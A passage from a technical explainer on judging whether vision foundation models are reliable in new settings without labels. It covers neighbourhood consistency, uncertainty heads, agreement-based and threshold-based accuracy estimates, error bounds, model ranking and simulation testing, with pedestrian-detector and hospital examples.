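If the nearest shared neighbour is at a distance of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.57, which is uninformative because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Steep heads also raise the limit. For the pedestrian detector, *L* is a quarter of the length of the weight list *w*, so training that makes the detector more confident by increasing its weights raises the limit too.

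The extended paper adds a result in the other direction. If no reference image is close to *x* in every space, then either *x* is far from all the reference images in every space, or the heads disagree about it. The proof assumes that a head never gives nearly the same answer for two very different representations. Park and colleagues offer linear heads as an example, but a linear head that turns a thousand numbers into one probability can't meet this condition, because any change to *z* at right angles to *w* leaves *p* unchanged. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than the theorem suggests.

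Neither theorem involves the correct answer. If ten heads all give the label "pedestrian" a 2% probability when the object is a pedestrian, the variance is zero and the bound still holds.

### Making an ensemble from one backbone

Most teams cannot pretrain ten backbones to check one of them, and MIT News reported this cost as a limitation of the original method. The single-model version replaces the ten backbones with noisy copies of one. To make each copy, it draws new small random numbers and adds one to each weight. It then compares neighbours as before. The reasoning is that an image has a fragile representation if its neighbours change when the weights change slightly.

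Too little noise leaves the copies nearly identical, so every image scores close to 1, while too much makes the neighbours random, so every image scores close to 0. Park and colleagues tried 21 noise levels, from 0.00001 to 1, and kept the one at which the scores of the pretraining images varied most. This method requires no labels, and it usually worked about as well as choosing the level with labels. In one of the worst cases, though, the correlation with reliability was 0.05, when the best level would have given 0.12.

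A team can add noise to a backbone's weights only if it has access to them. According to *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of recent medical models often release only the representations and withhold the weights to protect patients' privacy. A hospital without the weights would have to compare backbones from several suppliers instead.

Random noise is also a crude way to vary a model. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) splits each layer's weights into separate directions and varies only how strongly each contributes. The resulting ensemble performed about as well as separately trained models and added less than 1% to the number of parameters. Park and colleagues found that, on images from the pretraining dataset, noise along the directions that most affect the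 training loss worked better than plain noise, but few buyers of a backbone can calculate that loss.

### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues tested the score on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two image networks with about 12 and 26 million parameters. They pretrained each network with three methods that need no labels, training ten copies per method from different random starting weights. In one set of tests, they pretrained and evaluated on the same dataset, either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In the other, they pretrained on TinyImageNet and evaluated on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10. All four datasets contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals.

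To measure true reliability, they split each classification problem into one task for every pair of classes, so ten classes make 45 tasks. They trained a linear head for each task and averaged the heads' performance on each test image. They then checked whether images with higher scores were also more reliable.

Neighbourhood consistency was compared with three other scores, two of which come from out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data. The first is the distance from the test image to the nearest reference image, on the theory that an isolated image is unfamiliar. The second is the length of the representation, since familiar images tend to have longer ones. The third, feature variance, measures how much the raw representations differ between backbones.

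The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A tau of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a tau of 0 means a ranking no better than chance. The table shows average results with reliability measured by the Brier score. Its last column counts the negative results for both the Brier score and entropy.

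| Score | Average tau, same dataset | Average tau, new dataset | Negative results out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Length of representation | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Distance to nearest reference image | 0.11 | −0.03 | 23 |
| Feature variance | −0.05 | −0.11 | 51 |

Neighbourhood consistency was the best of the four scores in 45 of the 60 comparisons. A negative result means that a score ranks images the wrong way round more often than not. This would be dangerous in a car, and a team without labels would not find out. Feature variance gave negative results most of the time, as the rotation argument predicts. Neighbourhood consistency gave only two, both just below zero (−0.003 and −0.023), in additional tests with a single ten-class task.

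The correlations are less impressive in size, ranging from 0.01 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.42 means that the score orders about 71% of pairs correctly, and 0.01 means about half. The 0.42 is for entropy, and the best result for the Brier score was 0.37. Reliability was harder to predict when measured by the Brier score in all 30 settings. On a new dataset, the situation most like a deployment, the average tau of 0.12 corresponds to 56% of pairs in the right order. The length of the representation, which takes one line of code and a single backbone to compute, orders about 54% correctly.

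Park and colleagues use the example of a fox to explain why distance fails. One backbone places the fox next to a dog, and another places it next to a cat. The nearest reference image is close in both spaces, so the fox counts as reliable by distance, even though the two lists of neighbours overlap little. The distance score also depends on the choice of metric. For one ResNet-18 ensemble on CIFAR-10, replacing the angle between representations with straight-line distance lowered the tau of the distance score from 0.31 to −0.05, while the tau of neighbourhood consistency fell only from 0.37 to 0.32.

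The single-model version had an average tau of 0.21 on the same dataset and 0.13 on new datasets. These figures are for predicting how well one backbone does rather than the average of ten, so they don't show that noisy copies are as good as a real ensemble. But they suggest that the single-model version predicts almost as well.

The networks in these tests are far smaller than the models now on sale, and the pictures are much simpler than street scenes. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar measure to larger image models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, with ImageNet photographs as the reference set. They trained a small network to predict, from one model's representation of an image, how many neighbours that model shares with the others. The correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.70 to 0.77. A car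 could therefore estimate agreement while running only one backbone, but how useful that estimate is depends on how closely agreement tracks accuracy.

### Where agreement and accuracy come apart

Backbones that make the same mistakes can get a high reliability score. Ten copies trained on the same images by the same method, differing only in their random starting weights, are likely to share mistakes, and noisy copies of one backbone share even more. If every copy places a person pushing a bicycle at night among parked bicycles, the neighbours match and the score is high. The pathology backbones that group slides by hospital rather than by disease would probably score high too, because all of them could give a slide neighbours from the same hospital. Using backbones from several suppliers reduces this risk but, as with paired detectors, may not remove it.

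A backbone can also give inconsistent embeddings and still work well for a particular task. *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues, 2026) used sonar images of a cold-water coral reef in Norway, where a survey vehicle had passed over 12,686 patches of seabed at least twice. It compared two images of each patch, taken from different angles, using the same backbone (a small version of DINOv3). On average, only 1.3% of a patch's ten nearest neighbours in one image were among its ten nearest in the other. A simple head trained to recognise coral nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.93.

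The head could do this because it used only one direction in the representation. About 60% of the variation along that direction came from real differences between patches, compared with 20% for the representation as a whole. The neighbour lists depend on every direction, including the unstable ones that the head ignores. A team that rejected this backbone because of its neighbour lists would have lost a good coral detector.

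The warning from the unstable neighbours was partly correct. Horsley and colleagues also checked whether the head made the same decision about a patch in both images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.31 expected from two independent decisions with the same accuracy. The head was good at ranking a large number of patches, but its decision on a single patch often changed with the viewing angle. That may not matter for a map of a reef, but it would matter for a car that has to detect a pedestrian from changing angles.

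### A rival that learns from mistakes

Another approach is to train a small network to predict when a model will be wrong. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) froze a backbone and a classifier trained to sort photographs into about 21,000 categories, then added a small uncertainty head. During training, this head receives the representations of two photographs and learns to give a higher score to the one with the larger classification error. It can then score any image in a single pass, without reference images or a second backbone.

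The researchers then tested the head, without further training, on 12 datasets it had never seen. They counted an image as wrong if its nearest neighbour belonged to a different class, and calculated the AUROC for using uncertainty to separate wrong images from right ones. The AUROC was 0.76 for everyday objects, 0.74 for cat and dog breeds, 0.59 for car models, and 0.495, about chance, for house numbers. On the cat and dog dataset, refusing the most uncertain 10% of images cut the error rate from 22.8% to 19.6%. About half of the refused images would have been errors, but three-quarters of the errors remained.

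These figures measure something different from Kendall's tau, so they do not show which method is better. But the methods do respond to different problems. The uncertainty head responds to images that are blurred, partly covered or ambiguous even to people, but not to unfamiliar images. Its scores for the training photographs and the unseen datasets were almost indistinguishable (AUROC 0.503). Kirchhof and colleagues consider this an advantage, because every image in a new setting is unfamiliar and warnings about that would obscure all the others. But this head would not warn a car that meets an unfamiliar type of vehicle on a clear day.

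The method can also fail on images that the backbone represents well. In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied uncertainty heads trained on ordinary photographs to satellite and aerial images. The heads did worse than random guessing on almost every measure, although the backbones' representations were about as good as those of backbones trained on satellite and aerial images. But heads trained on aerial images of France worked well on images of forests in Chile and New Zealand. They worked best when the images had a similar resolution to those in training. Unlike neighbourhood consistency, the method therefore needs labelled data from a related setting.

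### Private data, competing suppliers and the decision to deploy

According to MIT News, people could use neighbourhood consistency to decide whether to apply a model in a certain setting without testing it on a real-world dataset. The article gives the example of health care, where privacy rules may prevent access to the data. They could also rank candidate models by their scores and check how well each one suits a particular type of patient. Hao Wang, one of the researchers, argues that when several models perform equally well on average, a patient would prefer the one that works best for them.

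The method is most useful when data are private. A hospital can run its own scans through several backbones, without labelling them or sending them anywhere, and find the groups of patients whose scans have different neighbours in different backbones. It still needs real scans from the new setting, because the score describes particular inputs, and it needs reference images. Park and colleagues used pretraining data, which a commercial supplier may refuse to share, so the hospital might have to use its own older scans. The theory then requires that the heads agree about those scans.

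Park and colleagues suggest also using the score to diagnose errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian and the score for that patch is low, the backbone is a likely cause, and retraining the head on more data may not help. If the score is high, the head is the better part to check first, although a shared blind spot would also produce a high score.

The evidence for using the score to rank candidate models is weaker, because the experiments ranked images within one set of backbones and did not test whether a backbone with a higher average score does better on real tasks. It may not, since a backbone that recorded only the brightness of an image would give almost the same neighbours however often its developers retrained it, and so would score very well but be useless for finding pedestrians. In the single-model version, each backbone also has its own noise level, so the average scores of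 two backbones are not on the same scale.

Other methods rank whole models directly. *When is an Embedding Model More Promising than Another?* (2024) estimates, without labels, how much of one model's representation can be reconstructed from another's, and ranks models higher when the others are easy to reconstruct from them. Its rankings correlated with actual performance at 0.90 across one set of 56 tasks and 0.94 across another set of 31. *FLARE*, by Jiang, Tang and colleagues, warns that existing methods of this kind can give unstable rankings of text models when the representations are long, and proposes a different estimator. There is also some support for comparing models by their neighbours. Among the models examined in *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), the overlap of neighbours between two models predicted performance on new tasks better than measures that compare the whole space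 at once. A team could reasonably use such rankings to decide which two or three backbones to test properly.

These scores aren't enough to approve a model for deployment, because none of them is a failure rate. Without labelled examples, a team can't convert an overlap of 0.3 into misses per million encounters. A conversion based on labels from the source data could fail when the data shifts, as temperature scaling can.

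It is also unclear how much the scores add to the confidence that a detector already reports. Park and colleagues measured how well their score predicts performance over all images, not just those where the head is confident. Kirchhof and colleagues compared their uncertainty head with the ordinary uncertainty of the original classifier, and the two performed about equally well. A score that is low only when confidence is also low would trigger the fallback only in cases where low confidence already triggers it.

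A team can test this on a held-out labelled city, as for calibration, but the city must also be kept out of the detector's training. The team identifies the pedestrians the detector confidently misses there, then sorts all the detector's confident answers for the city by neighbourhood consistency. If the lowest tenth contains about 10% of the confident misses, the score is no better than picking at random. If it contains half of them, sending that tenth to the fallback would halve the rate of unguarded misses, provided the fallback works and the car can tolerate the fallback acting that often.

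## Predicting accuracy in a new setting without labels

Neighbourhood consistency and similar scores can rank images or models, but they do not give an error rate. Other methods estimate a trained model's accuracy in a new setting, using labelled data from the original setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one, such as the millions of frames a camera car records in a new city. These estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But each method assumes something about how the two settings differ, and a team can't fully check that assumption without labels from the new setting.

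### Why no method works everywhere

Two hospitals could have identical archives of chest scans but different patients. In the first, many patients once had tuberculosis, so a faint shadow of one kind is usually an old scar. In the second, the same shadow is usually a tumour. A model that always calls this shadow a scar would be mostly right about these scans in the first hospital and mostly wrong in the second. A method that estimates accuracy using only the scans and the model's answers would give both hospitals the same estimate, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

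*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that a team can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model on the target data only if the team's assumptions about the shift allow just one relationship between the target inputs and their labels. This holds even with unlimited source data and target inputs. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

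Two common assumptions about how a new setting differs can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given kind of input is as likely as before to show a pedestrian. Under label shift, the share of inputs that show pedestrians changes, but inputs with pedestrians look the same as before, and so do inputs without them.

Suppose a crude detector answers "pedestrian" whenever a patch contains an upright shape. Of the team's 1,000 source patches, 500 show pedestrians, and 450 of those contain an upright shape. Of the other 500, 150 contain an upright shape such as a post. In the new city, 720 of 1,000 unlabelled patches contain an upright shape, compared with 600 of the source patches.

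| Per 1,000 patches | Source city | New city, if covariate shift | New city, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| False alarms | 150 | 180 | 90 |
| Error rate | 20% | 21.5% | 16% |

The unlabelled patches fit both assumptions equally well. The label-shift assumption gives the lower error rate but twice as many missed pedestrians. A team that cares mainly about misses therefore can't rely on an estimate of overall accuracy, even a correct one, and most of these methods predict overall accuracy.

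The covariate-shift column is an example of reweighting, in which each source patch with an upright shape counts 1.2 times and each of the others 0.7 times, so that the source data match the new city. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) choose such weights automatically, matching selected statistics of the target data and otherwise keeping the weights as equal as possible. They report estimates of target error 30–70% better than those of earlier methods, but they designed the method for tables of meaningful features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, not for images. They note that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the two settings are so different that no single model does well in both.

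### Counting answers below a cut-off

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method for images and text called average thresholded confidence. It has four steps.

1. The team runs the finished model on labelled source images that it did not use for training, and counts the errors. Suppose there are 1,000 errors in 10,000 images, or 10%.
2. It finds the cut-off that leaves 1,000 of the 10,000 answers below it. This might be a confidence of 71%.
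3. It runs the model on 10,000 unlabelled target images and counts the answers below the same cut-off. Suppose there are 2,300.
4. It predicts an error rate of 23%, and so an accuracy of 77%.

This cut-off has nothing to do with the threshold that triggers a fallback, and the answers below it are not necessarily the wrong ones. In any setting,

error rate = share below the cut-off + share above it but wrong − share below it but right

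On the source data, the last two terms cancel because of how the team chose the cut-off. The method assumes that they also cancel on the target data.

Confident errors can make this assumption false. Suppose 800 of the 2,300 low-confidence answers are right. The predicted accuracy of 77% is then correct only if exactly 800 of the high-confidence answers are wrong. If fog makes the model confidently wrong 1,800 times, its accuracy is 67%, but the method still predicts 77% because it counts only low-confidence answers.

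The table shows the method's average error in percentage points on four kinds of shift. It also shows the errors of two simpler estimates: the model's average confidence and the share of images on which two separately trained models agree. All three use temperature scaling on source data, though this does not affect agreement.

| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
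|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes in the photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds within each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unfamiliar kinds within each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the test data contained kinds that were missing from the training data, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. The same could happen to a pedestrian detector trained on people on foot and then used where people ride electric scooters. An error of 11 or 18 points could easily make an unusable model look acceptable.

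Confidence can't be used to predict a drop in accuracy if the shift leaves confidence unchanged. At the hypothetical hospital C, for example, an accuracy estimate based on the head's confidence would stay at 90% while the head's actual accuracy fell to about 50%.

That head used only the slides' colours. In theory, a model that relies only partly on a shortcut is less of a problem. Garg and colleagues analysed an idealised classifier that uses one reliable feature and one shortcut. Thresholded confidence estimated its accuracy correctly however often the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in the target data. In this example, the confident errors and the low-confidence right answers both come from cases where the shortcut is wrong, so they increase together. But the method can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature no longer reaches its strongest values, as might happen with a pedestrian's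 outline at dusk.

### Predicting accuracy from agreement between models

Comparing several models avoids relying on the confidence of any one of them. The theory for estimating accuracy from how often two models agree assumes that the models are calibrated, but they often are not after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of prediction methods, found that agreement can still rank results by accuracy when calibration is poor. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic pictures of everyday things. But the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was higher on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926).

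A correct ranking does not make the estimates themselves correct. In another test on RxRx1, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, agreement differed from accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on average. Baek and colleagues also found a way to correct it. Earlier research had plotted many models by their source and target accuracy, and the points often lay close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the source and target agreement of pairs of neural networks lie close to nearly the same line:

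Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + *b*

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + *b*

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The points fit a straight line better after this conversion. A team can measure agreement without labels, so it can find the slope *a* and the intercept *b* from the second equation and use them in the first.

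Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 92% of source images and 79.5% of target images, and another pair agrees on 80% and 64.5%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.3. A model with a source accuracy of 90% has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.3 gives 0.724, or a target accuracy of 77%.

In practice, a team would fit the line to many pairs of models. Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. On satellite images, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. They also developed a version that uses each model's own agreement with the others and needs at least three models. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images and 0.3 on RxRx1, compared with 1.5 and 3.0 for thresholded confidence. The models can also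 be versions of one network saved at different points in its training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two other shifts.

Baek and colleagues found the pattern by experiment and knew of no prior reason to expect it. It also seems specific to neural networks, because the two lines had different slopes for older methods such as random forests.

This method lets a team check for one kind of failure without labels. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy probably doesn't either. Neither followed a line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. R², which measures how closely points fit a line and equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, compared with more than 0.99 for both on the satellite images. Networks with the same accuracy at the source hospitals had very different accuracy at the new one, so a hospital could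 not have used source accuracy to choose between them. The average prediction error was 5.5 points.

### Getting varied models from one backbone

The networks in the original study were mostly trained separately, often for a long time. A team that fine-tunes one pretrained backbone gets models that are much more alike. These models may keep agreeing in the new setting even as their accuracy falls, which would make the predicted accuracy too high.

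*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the heads differ: starting each from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training images, and training on different random subsets of them. The researchers trained heads on the image backbone CLIP using CIFAR-10, then tested them on damaged versions of the images. The average error in predicted accuracy was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with subsets. These errors are relative to the true accuracy, so for a model that is right 50% of the time, an error of 14.6% is about 7 percentage points.

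A team cannot detect this lack of variety by checking whether agreement follows a line. When the heads were trained on shuffled data or on subsets of the data, the points still lay close to a line, but its slope was too high, so it underestimated the fall in accuracy. The team needs to start its heads from different random weights even if the line fits well.

Even with varied heads, the method can fail badly on some shifts. The table compares the simpler version of the method with thresholded confidence, again using relative errors.

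| Shift | R² of agreement | Error of agreement line | Error of thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other image styles to product photographs | above 0.95 | 11.8% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with glass blur | 0.93 | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet with glass blur | 0.87 | 71.8% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.85 | 56.7% | 42.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6.4% | 6.5% |

The error was 63.5% in the case with an R² of 0.93, even though that looks like a good fit. The researchers therefore relied on the method only when R² was above 0.95. A poor fit doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, since Camelyon17 had the weakest fit and the smallest error in the table, but it leaves the team with no reason to trust the estimate. A dirty lens or a camera at night would also produce blur and noise, so a car maker would have to check the fit separately for each condition and use another method where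 the fit is weak.

The method also failed to give reliable predictions when the researchers compared saved versions of a language model without fine-tuning them, because the points did not follow a line closely enough. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model as supplied therefore has little reason to expect the method to work.

### An upper limit on the error rate

An estimate can be accurate on average but too optimistic for the one setting a team cares about. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) instead calculates an upper limit on the error rate, in three steps.

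1. The team trains a second classifier, the critic, on representations from the model's own backbone. The critic learns to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on target images.
2. Using other images, the team measures how often the critic and the model disagree in each setting.
3. It adds the increase in disagreement to the model's source error, along with an allowance for chance.

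The formula is

target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + √((*n*_S + 4*n*_T) × ln(1/*δ*) / (2 × *n*_S × *n*_T))

Here *n*_S and *n*_T are the numbers of source and target images, and *δ* is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the limit too low. Suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 25% of target images. With 10,000 images from each setting and *δ* = 1%, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points. The upper limit on target error is 10 + (25 − 2) + 3.4 = 36.4%, so the model should be right at least 63.6% of the time in the target setting.

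If the critic's answers were the true labels, the model's error would rise by 23 points. The method assumes that the real labels would not raise it by more than that. This assumption is plausible because training makes the critic as unfavourable to the model as possible, while nobody chose the real labels to make the model fail.

A critic can expose some errors that don't show in the head's confidence. At hospital C, a critic that used the tissue instead of the colours would disagree with the head on 10% of the source slides and about 50% of hospital C's. The limit would be 10 + 40 = 50%, plus the allowance, which is high enough to cover the head's real error rate. But the critic can use the tissue only if the representation it receives contains the relevant differences. A critic that receives only the head's output scores, which reflect only colour, can't find the better diagnosis.

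Rosenfeld and Garg tested both kinds of critic on 11 sets of images. In the table, a prediction counts as safe if the true error rate was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average difference from true error | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Upper limit, critic uses output scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Upper limit, critic uses the full representation | 28.1 points | 100% |

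Thresholded confidence gave the closest predictions but overestimated accuracy 70% of the time, and estimates of this kind tended to overestimate it most where the model did worst. The upper limits on error almost always held, but they were so high that a team using them would reject some good models.

The table excludes backbones trained to make source and target images look alike, which is meant to help a model adapt. This training hides the differences that a critic relies on. With these backbones, the limit based on output scores was safe in only 75% of cases, while the limit based on the full representation was safe in all of them.

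A team could instead make an ordinary estimate more cautious by adding a safety margin based on settings where it has labels. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by setting the margin on all but one of their datasets and applying it to the remaining one. The adjusted estimates were safe slightly less often than intended, and on average they were further from the truth than the upper limit was.

This method is not precise enough to show that a detector misses no more than one pedestrian in a million. Even if the critic showed no extra disagreement, shrinking the margin for sampling error to one in a million would take more than ten trillion images from each setting. The method is more useful for ruling a model out. If a simple critic agrees with the model on source images but disagrees on a third of the images from a new city, the team should get labels for some of those images before going further.

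### Using a second general-purpose model as a reference

A critic that shares the model's backbone can miss the model's errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the model with a separate general-purpose model, either CLIP or a similar model called SigLIP. Its method, FRAP, first adjusts the temperature of this reference model so that its confidence is on a similar scale to the original model's. For each image, FRAP then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It scores the image by how well the original model's answer matches this average. The last step is the same as for thresholded confidence, with a cut-off chosen on source data.

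Suppose the model gives a patch a 90% chance of showing a pedestrian. If the reference gives it 80%, the average is 85% and the score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. If the reference gives it only 20%, the average falls to 55% and the score to 0.54. The patch is more likely to fall below the cut-off in the second case, even though the model is equally confident in both. The method can therefore catch confident errors, provided that the reference doesn't make them too.

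With CLIP as the reference, FRAP's estimates differed from the true error rate by an average of 6.5 percentage points across 18 test settings, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. FRAP was the most accurate method in six of the 18 settings. On new photographs of the everyday objects and animals in CIFAR-10, its estimates were off by 2.1 points, and those of the best alternative by 7.0. FRAP did worse on handwritten digits, where it was off by 12.4 points and a simple method based on the change in average confidence was off by 2.0. Li and colleagues say that the results depend on how well the reference model performs on the new images.

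Much of FRAP's accuracy appears to come from how it combines and thresholds the scores, rather than from the reference. Replacing the reference with random predictions raised the average error only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than thresholded confidence. Using CLIP's answers alone as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points. A good estimate therefore doesn't prove that the reference classifies the images correctly.

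The tested models were ordinary image networks, none built on CLIP or SigLIP. A car maker that builds its detector on CLIP should choose a different reference model, because the detector and the reference would otherwise fail on the same kinds of images.

### Ranking models for a new hospital

A hospital choosing between several models may only need to know how they rank. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked five medical models and the general-purpose model CLIP on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The labelled source scans came from one of three American collections, and the target scans came from PadChest, a Spanish collection that none of the models had trained on.

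The method groups the target scans by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, it trains two small classifiers. The first learns to distinguish the group's scans, all labelled healthy, from source scans that show pneumonia. The second learns to distinguish the same scans, all labelled as pneumonia, from healthy source scans. The method then tests both classifiers on other labelled source scans. If the group is healthy, the first classifier should do well and the second badly. If the group is an even mixture, they should do about equally well. A large difference suggests that the model has separated healthy patients from sick ones, and the model's score combines these differences across the groups.

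The researchers trained a small head on each model and compared this ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.943 in all three cases, which for six models means that two neighbouring models had swapped places. Without trained heads, the correlation ranged from 0.714 to 0.943.

Ranking the models by their accuracy on source scans often worked as well as the new method or better. With 7,506 labelled scans for this comparison, it gave exactly the right order. The new method was more useful when labels were scarce. With 100 scans from one of the smaller collections, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source accuracy. With 50 scans from the largest collection, both did poorly, at 0.683 and 0.605.

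To calculate the scores, the researchers also selected target scans so that the share with pneumonia was the same as in the source data. This made the task easier, but a hospital could not do it without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers say that the method does not need this step, but the results do not show how well it works without it. The tests covered only one disease and one target collection. Even the best of the six models may miss too many cases, so a hospital would need to test it on labelled scans of its own before using it.

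### Predicting from earlier test results

Another source of evidence is how other models have done on other data. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator on many pairs of models and shifted datasets for which the true accuracy is known. The evaluator learns how changes between source and target data relate to accuracy, then adapts to a new model. To provide enough examples, an image generator alters the lighting, materials, camera, background and surroundings, including the weather, without changing the labels.

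This approach assumes that the next shift will resemble earlier ones. Garg and colleagues tested a simpler version by fitting a line to results from familiar kinds of living things and using it to predict accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. The fitted line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points, but thresholded confidence, without this fitting, had an error of 10.2. Similarly, a car maker that has tested many AI models in rain and fog may learn little from those results about how a new model will handle an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

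Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* describes ADeLe, a method that starts from the difficulty of the task instead of statistics about the target data. It rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other factors such as how common the task is on the internet. A mathematics question might score 1 for formal knowledge if it is simple and 5 if it needs advanced expertise. An AI model rates the questions using written instructions, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

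The researchers rated 16,000 examples for difficulty on several scales, drawing them from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and used them to measure 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success. Comparing these abilities with a new question's difficulty on the same scales predicts whether the model will answer it correctly. A hospital that wants a language model to answer questions about referral letters could rate a few hundred such questions and predict the model's accuracy before anyone had worked out the answers.

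For models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, these predictions were right about 88% of the time, including on unfamiliar tasks. How useful that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. A safety team would therefore also need to know what share of the failures the method predicted.

All 15 models were language models, and Microsoft describes extending ADeLe to multimodal and physical systems as future work. The method also relies on its rating scales to capture what makes a task hard. For a pedestrian detector, that might be glare, a dark coat or a partly hidden body, and a team would have to develop scales for these and test them on labelled images before using the predictions.

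## Testing on simulated and generated scenes

Simulation can supply labels that a team lacks, because the software that draws a pedestrian also records the pedestrian's position. The team can also stage encounters that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a child running out from behind a parked van at dusk, and repeat them thousands of times. The resulting failure rate applies to real roads only if the team knows how often such encounters happen there and the detector responds to simulated images much as it would to real ones.

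### Replayed, built and generated scenes

The simplest method, called an open-loop test, is to replay a recorded drive to the new model. The images are real, but the model's decisions can't change them. If the driver in the recording braked for a cyclist, the images show the car slowing down even when the model would have driven on. In a closed-loop test, the car's steering and braking change what its cameras show next, so a bad decision can end in a simulated collision.

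Closed-loop tests often use scenes that designers model in three dimensions, as for a video game. Software then computes the view from the car. The team controls every detail of the streets, vehicles and people, but has to model each one, including coats, puddles and headlights. Software can also reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a recorded drive. This looks like the real street, but the images become distorted if the simulated car moves far from the original route, because the recording has no views from there.

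Generative models produce the sensor data directly, without a hand-built or reconstructed scene. Waymo (2026) describes one such simulator, the Waymo World Model. The company built it by further training Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model pretrained on a very large and varied set of videos, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, for example to test whether it could safely have kept driving where it had yielded. They can also rearrange the road, traffic signals and other road users, or use text prompts to make changes such as adding snow or turning day to night. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur.

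Pretraining on other people's videos allows the simulator to produce situations that Waymo's cars have never recorded. For those situations, the company has no sensor data of its own to compare with the simulation. Waymo calls the simulations hyper-realistic, but its account gives no measurement of how closely they match reality.

### Weighting failures back to their real frequency

Dangerous encounters are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on the road, so a team that simulates traffic at random needs an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling reduces that number. The team simulates dangerous encounters far more often than they occur, then gives each failure in them less weight. The derivation takes one line:

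failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a kind of encounter, *p*(*x*) is its real frequency, *q*(*x*) is its share of the simulated runs, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the car fails in it. The two sums are equal because *q*(*x*) cancels. The right-hand sum is an average over the simulated runs, with each failure weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

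Suppose that a child runs out in one encounter in 100,000, and the team stages this in half of its 20,000 runs.

| Encounter | Real frequency | Share of runs | Weight of each failure | Failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 500 |
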